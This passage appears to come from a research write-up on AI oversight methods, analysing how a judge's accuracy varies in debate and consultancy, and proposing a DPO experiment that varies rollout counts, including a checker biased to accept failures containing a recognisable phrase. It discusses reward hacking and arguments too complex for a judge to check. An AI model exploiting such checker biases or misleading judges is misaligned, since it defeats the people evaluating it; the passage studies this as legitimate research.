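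which is highest at $u=0$, where the judge believes the consultant half the time. With $t=0.47$, accuracy is about 67% when the consultant wins 36% of the time, 68% when it wins 50%, and 61% when it wins 82%.

The real consultant moved from 36% to about half, the range in which this model predicts almost no change. Its flat accuracy is therefore weak evidence that optimising a judge's confidence does harm, and a longer run would be a better test. Debate isn't safe in general either, because a trick that works better for the wrong side, such as an argument too complicated for the judge to check, doesn't cancel out. The positive result for debate comes from one type of question, and an earlier attempt to train debaters, by Radhakrishnan in 2023, didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

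### An experiment that varies K

No published experiment appears to vary K and track true quality throughout DPO training. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* trained models with different numbers of rollouts but compared their resulting accuracy, not curves of quality against KL distance. The debate study tracked quality throughout training but kept the number of continuations fixed.

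One set of rollouts would be enough for most of the experiment. A frozen completer writes 64 rollouts from each candidate step in a fixed collection of pairs, and the researchers train copies of the same model for eight passes under four conditions:

1. Every pass uses labels from the same eight rollouts.
2. Every pass uses labels from a different eight, so that the noise is fresh.
3. Every pass uses labels from all 64.
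4. Every pass uses a different eight, but the checker wrongly accepts some failures that contain a recognisable phrase.

At regular checkpoints, the researchers would record the KL divergence, the estimated reward under that condition's checker, and accuracy on new problems as judged by a reliable checker. They would need to plot the results against KL divergence, because labels from 64 rollouts also produce stronger preferences at the same beta. Repeating the runs with several values of beta and several random seeds would show whether a small peak is real. For ten-step solutions to 1,000 problems, with two candidates per step, the rollouts would take about 32 hours on one A100 at the generation speed used earlier.

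If memorising flipped labels causes the decline, the model trained on the same eight rollouts should peak early and the one with fresh labels should level off. The biased checker should cause a decline even with fresh rollouts. All four curves could also turn down at about the same distance, which is plausible because the 2024 study found declines within a single pass. In that case, the main cause is how DPO moves probability to outputs outside the pairs, and a larger K would do little to delay the decline.
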